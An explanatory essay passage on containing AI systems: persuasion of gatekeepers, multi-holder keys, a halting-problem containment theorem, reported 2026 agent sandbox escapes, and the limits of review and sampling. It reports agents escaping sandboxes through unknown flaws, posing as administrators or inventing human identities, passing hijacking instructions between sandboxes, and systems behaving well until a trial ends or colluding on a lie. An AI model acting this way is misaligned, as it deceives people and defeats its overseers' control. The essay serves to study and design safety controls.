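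The game has weaknesses as evidence. It was played only a few times, the gatekeepers risked little, and Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge what worked. But it does show that some people who expected to refuse gave in.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, since revised), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion directly in a much larger experiment, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first study, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

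The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two studies was higher than the average for AI.

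The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI model that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers restricted an AI model to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted model wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

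This result is useful for designing a boundary because a cap on the length and speed of messages is a structural control that limits persuasion without anyone having to recognise a manipulative argument. However, the restricted model was still about as persuasive as a coached champion, and a future model might be more persuasive within 50 words. A cap also doesn't protect a gatekeeper whom a champion debater could already persuade.

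In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised the average gift by about 21p, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7p. In the opinion studies, the AI models' effect had mostly faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would do little to protect a locked door, because a key holder who has been persuaded needs only a minute to open it.

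Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who weren't guarding anything and had no duty to refuse. A shift of 13 points on a policy question is far from getting a trained officer to break a rule. But a real insider might have months to persuade an officer instead of 14 minutes, and could learn about the officer first.

An insider can also hide that it is an AI system. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents that took over an old wiki posed as one of its administrators, and agents in a UK government security test invented human identities to deceive people.

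Requiring several key holders helps. Suppose an AI system has an independent 20% chance of persuading any one of seven holders. The chance that it persuades at least one is

1 − 0.8<sup>7</sup> ≈ 79%.

The chance that the insider persuades at least three holders, the number the root key ceremony needs, is about 15%. Any holder who refuses can also warn the others. But the 15% estimate assumes that the holders decide independently, which is doubtful because an argument that persuades one trained officer will probably appeal to another with the same training.

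It may be better to keep the people who talk to the system away from the keys. A scientist who reads a confined system's answers but has no authority to release it cannot do so, however persuasive the answers are. The system would then have to persuade a key holder through the scientist, which is possible but slower and gives someone else a chance to object. An organisation can also require a digital signature on every request to a key holder, so that a false name is not enough to impersonate someone.

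*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered?*, an essay from a 2022 training programme, argues that every additional channel between researchers and a capable system gives the system another way to manipulate them. A channel could be a tool for inspecting the model's internal workings or one more researcher. The essay suggests that the expected harm from a channel may sometimes outweigh the value of what researchers learn from it.

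### Whether the theory of computation rules out containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) presents what looks like a proof that containment is impossible. The argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever, which is known as the halting problem.

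Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it would harm people, and otherwise allows it to act. Such a strategy needs a test for harm. The proof shows that no test can work for every program:

1. Take any program T and any input. Build a new program that first runs T on that input and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
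2. Running T harms nobody, because it is isolated from the outside world. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when T finishes.
3. A perfect test for harm, applied to the new program, would reveal whether T finishes.
4. Turing showed that no program can always do that, so the perfect test cannot exist.

For instance, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians spent more than 250 years without settling whether such a number exists. If the new program fires a missile once T stops, anyone who wants to know whether the program is harmful has to settle that question first.

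The proof is sound, but it concerns a test that structural controls do not use. If the computer running the program has no connection to the missile, the program cannot fire it, whatever is true of the even numbers. The proof's second step also relies on isolation to make T harmless without analyzing what T does.

The theorem doesn't rule out structural controls, because they are allowed to block harmless actions along with harmful ones. It rules out only a control that blocks everything harmful and nothing harmless, which is what a machine must have to count as "containable". Disconnecting a computer, for example, also blocks a program that would have sent the missile crew a correct weather forecast.

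Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can prove useful properties of restricted kinds of program, but they doubt that this could help with a superintelligence, which would have to be a general-purpose program that takes the state of the world as input. They are probably right about proofs concerning the superintelligence itself, but the seL4 proof was about the kernel. It held for any program that might run in a partition, so nobody had to analyse the copy of Linux that the attackers controlled.

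The theorem matters more when a program leaves confinement. Suppose a confined system writes a program and the operators want to run it on an ordinary computer. No general test can tell them whether it is safe. They could accept only programs that are simple enough to analyse or that come with a proof of specific properties, but they would then have to reject many good programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that complete isolation would work in a sense, for example by keeping the machine inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They object on practical grounds, because isolation gives up the enormous benefits that a superintelligence might offer.

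### Whether the failures so far came from poor construction

Many security engineers think the escapes of 2026 had more to do with weak sandboxes than with the models' capabilities. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, wrote that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked most networks in the same way. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes".

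TechRadar's article, by the chief executive of Coder, makes a similar argument. Coder sells software development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He estimates from public information alone that OpenAI's network boundary deserved a 2 out of 4 and its credential handling a 0 or 1. He also criticises the scale for ignoring what happens after containment fails, including how quickly an alert reaches a person.

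Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the earliest from April, support this view even more clearly. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner had left the access open, so Claude did not have to break a boundary to reach those systems.

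James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that researchers had long known such breaches were possible, although as recently as 2025 some people dismissed the worry as science fiction. He and two colleagues had designed a stronger container called Guillotine. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, describes it as cut off from outside networks, enforced by hardware and equipped with fail-safes like those of a nuclear plant. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), the design accounts for the possibility that an AI system will study the software and hardware confining it. Mickens therefore agrees with the engineers that better construction would help, but he expects a much more capable AI system than most sandboxes are designed to contain.

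The cryptographer Matthew Green took up the dispute in September 2026 in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, saying he was mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. The history he recounts has evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April, and by late May they had found one through a series of previously unknown flaws in the only program that could pass traffic out. Software updates would not have prevented this, because nobody had published a fix.

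OpenAI's staff also made ordinary mistakes. In late May, a team saw an agent posting on the improvised message board and did nothing. It acted in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the program, and then rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, the agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that this, combined with text that hijacks an agent, provides "the two halves of a worm", a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. He points out that email, Slack or shared documents could replace the package store.

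This weakens but does not refute the argument from poor construction. A careful engineer could have given each test its own package store, as the principle of least common mechanism recommends. But office agents are useful largely because they read messages and write replies, so a company can't remove that shared channel without losing most of their usefulness.

These incidents do not settle the matter for either side, because the containers that the capable agents escaped had known kinds of weakness. A much better test of Bostrom's claim would be a long attempt by a leading model to escape from a small, formally verified kernel on hardware with no network connection, but nobody has reported one. Even a failed attempt would be limited evidence because, as Anderson explained in 1972, it would show only that this attacker did not succeed.

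### What a useful system has to let out

Both sides accept that a system affects the world through any output people use. A perfectly sealed system is useless, except perhaps to show that it can run. Each opening makes the system more useful but also gives it another way to do harm.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes this trade-off in Codex, the company's programming agent. By default, the agent's commands can change files in the project folder but have no network access. This blocks direct theft of data but also stops the agent from downloading software a project needs. The sandbox lets commands read most files on the computer, including any that contain passwords, because a stricter rule would break many ordinary programming tools.

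An agent can also cause harm outside its sandbox through the files it is allowed to change. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a helper program stored in the project folder. If the user's text editor runs that program whenever the user saves a file, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions, even though the agent itself never left the sandbox. OpenAI therefore also relies on training the model to use its access as the user intended.

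Competition and convenience tend to widen the access that agents are given over time. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It says that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. If failures become half as likely but four times as damaging, the expected damage doubles. Anthropic adds that as agents become more capable, companies lose more by not using them, which pushes companies towards adopting them.

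Developers can also make this trade by narrowing the model's subject matter instead of its channel. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a forum post, favours a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics. The model would learn as little as possible about people, so it should be worse at manipulating them. It could be very valuable to engineers, but it would be no use for negotiating a contract, answering customers or most of the office work that companies now give to agents.

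### When the overseer cannot judge the output

Most organisations expect a person to review the system's output, but this may not achieve much if the system is more capable than the reviewer. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether participants thought their partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. These were members of the public discussing policy. Specialists would do better in their own field, but they will eventually face the same problem with a system that knows more than they do.

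Adding more checks doesn't solve it. Carlsmith points out that even an overseer who could recognise every harmful action might not be able to afford to examine them all. One response is to check a random sample. If the overseer checks 1% of actions, the chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful ones is

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%,

but the chance of catching a single harmful action is only 1%. For an overseer who cannot recognise harm, both figures are zero.

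A program can check some outputs, such as mathematical proofs, without human judgement, but it cannot check most of what people want from an AI system.

Other outputs can be tested by their effects. If an AI system proposes a medicine, a clinical trial can measure whether patients recover, even if no chemist understands how the system chose the molecule. Such tests catch only harm that appears during the trial. Software is harder to test this way because a program can check the date and behave perfectly until the trial ends. A more capable system will probably be better at predicting which tests its work has to pass.

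A third possibility is to confine the output as well as the system. An operator who cannot tell whether a program is safe can run it in its own compartment, with access only to the data it needs and a limit on any money it may move. The overseer then has to judge the boundary and not the program. A company could use an untrusted pricing program, for example, if another program refuses any price more than 5% away from last week's. The loss is limited even if every price is dishonest, although a price that stays just inside the limit every week can still drift a long way in a year:

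1.05<sup>52</sup> ≈ 12.6,

so an item that cost £10 in January could cost about £126 by December unless there is also a limit on the total change.

The operator could also ask several systems the same question and accept an answer only if they all agree on it. This helps with ordinary mistakes if developers built the systems separately. But strong models often make the same errors, and several dishonest systems might settle on the same lie without communicating.

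These methods are least helpful when the output is advice about the controls themselves. Suppose a company asks a highly capable system whether the company can safely relax the system's limits. No program can check the answer, because "safely" has no exact definition. The company could relax the limits on trial, but an untrustworthy system would have good reason to behave well until the trial ended. The remaining option is to keep the limits and forgo whatever the system could have done with more freedom.
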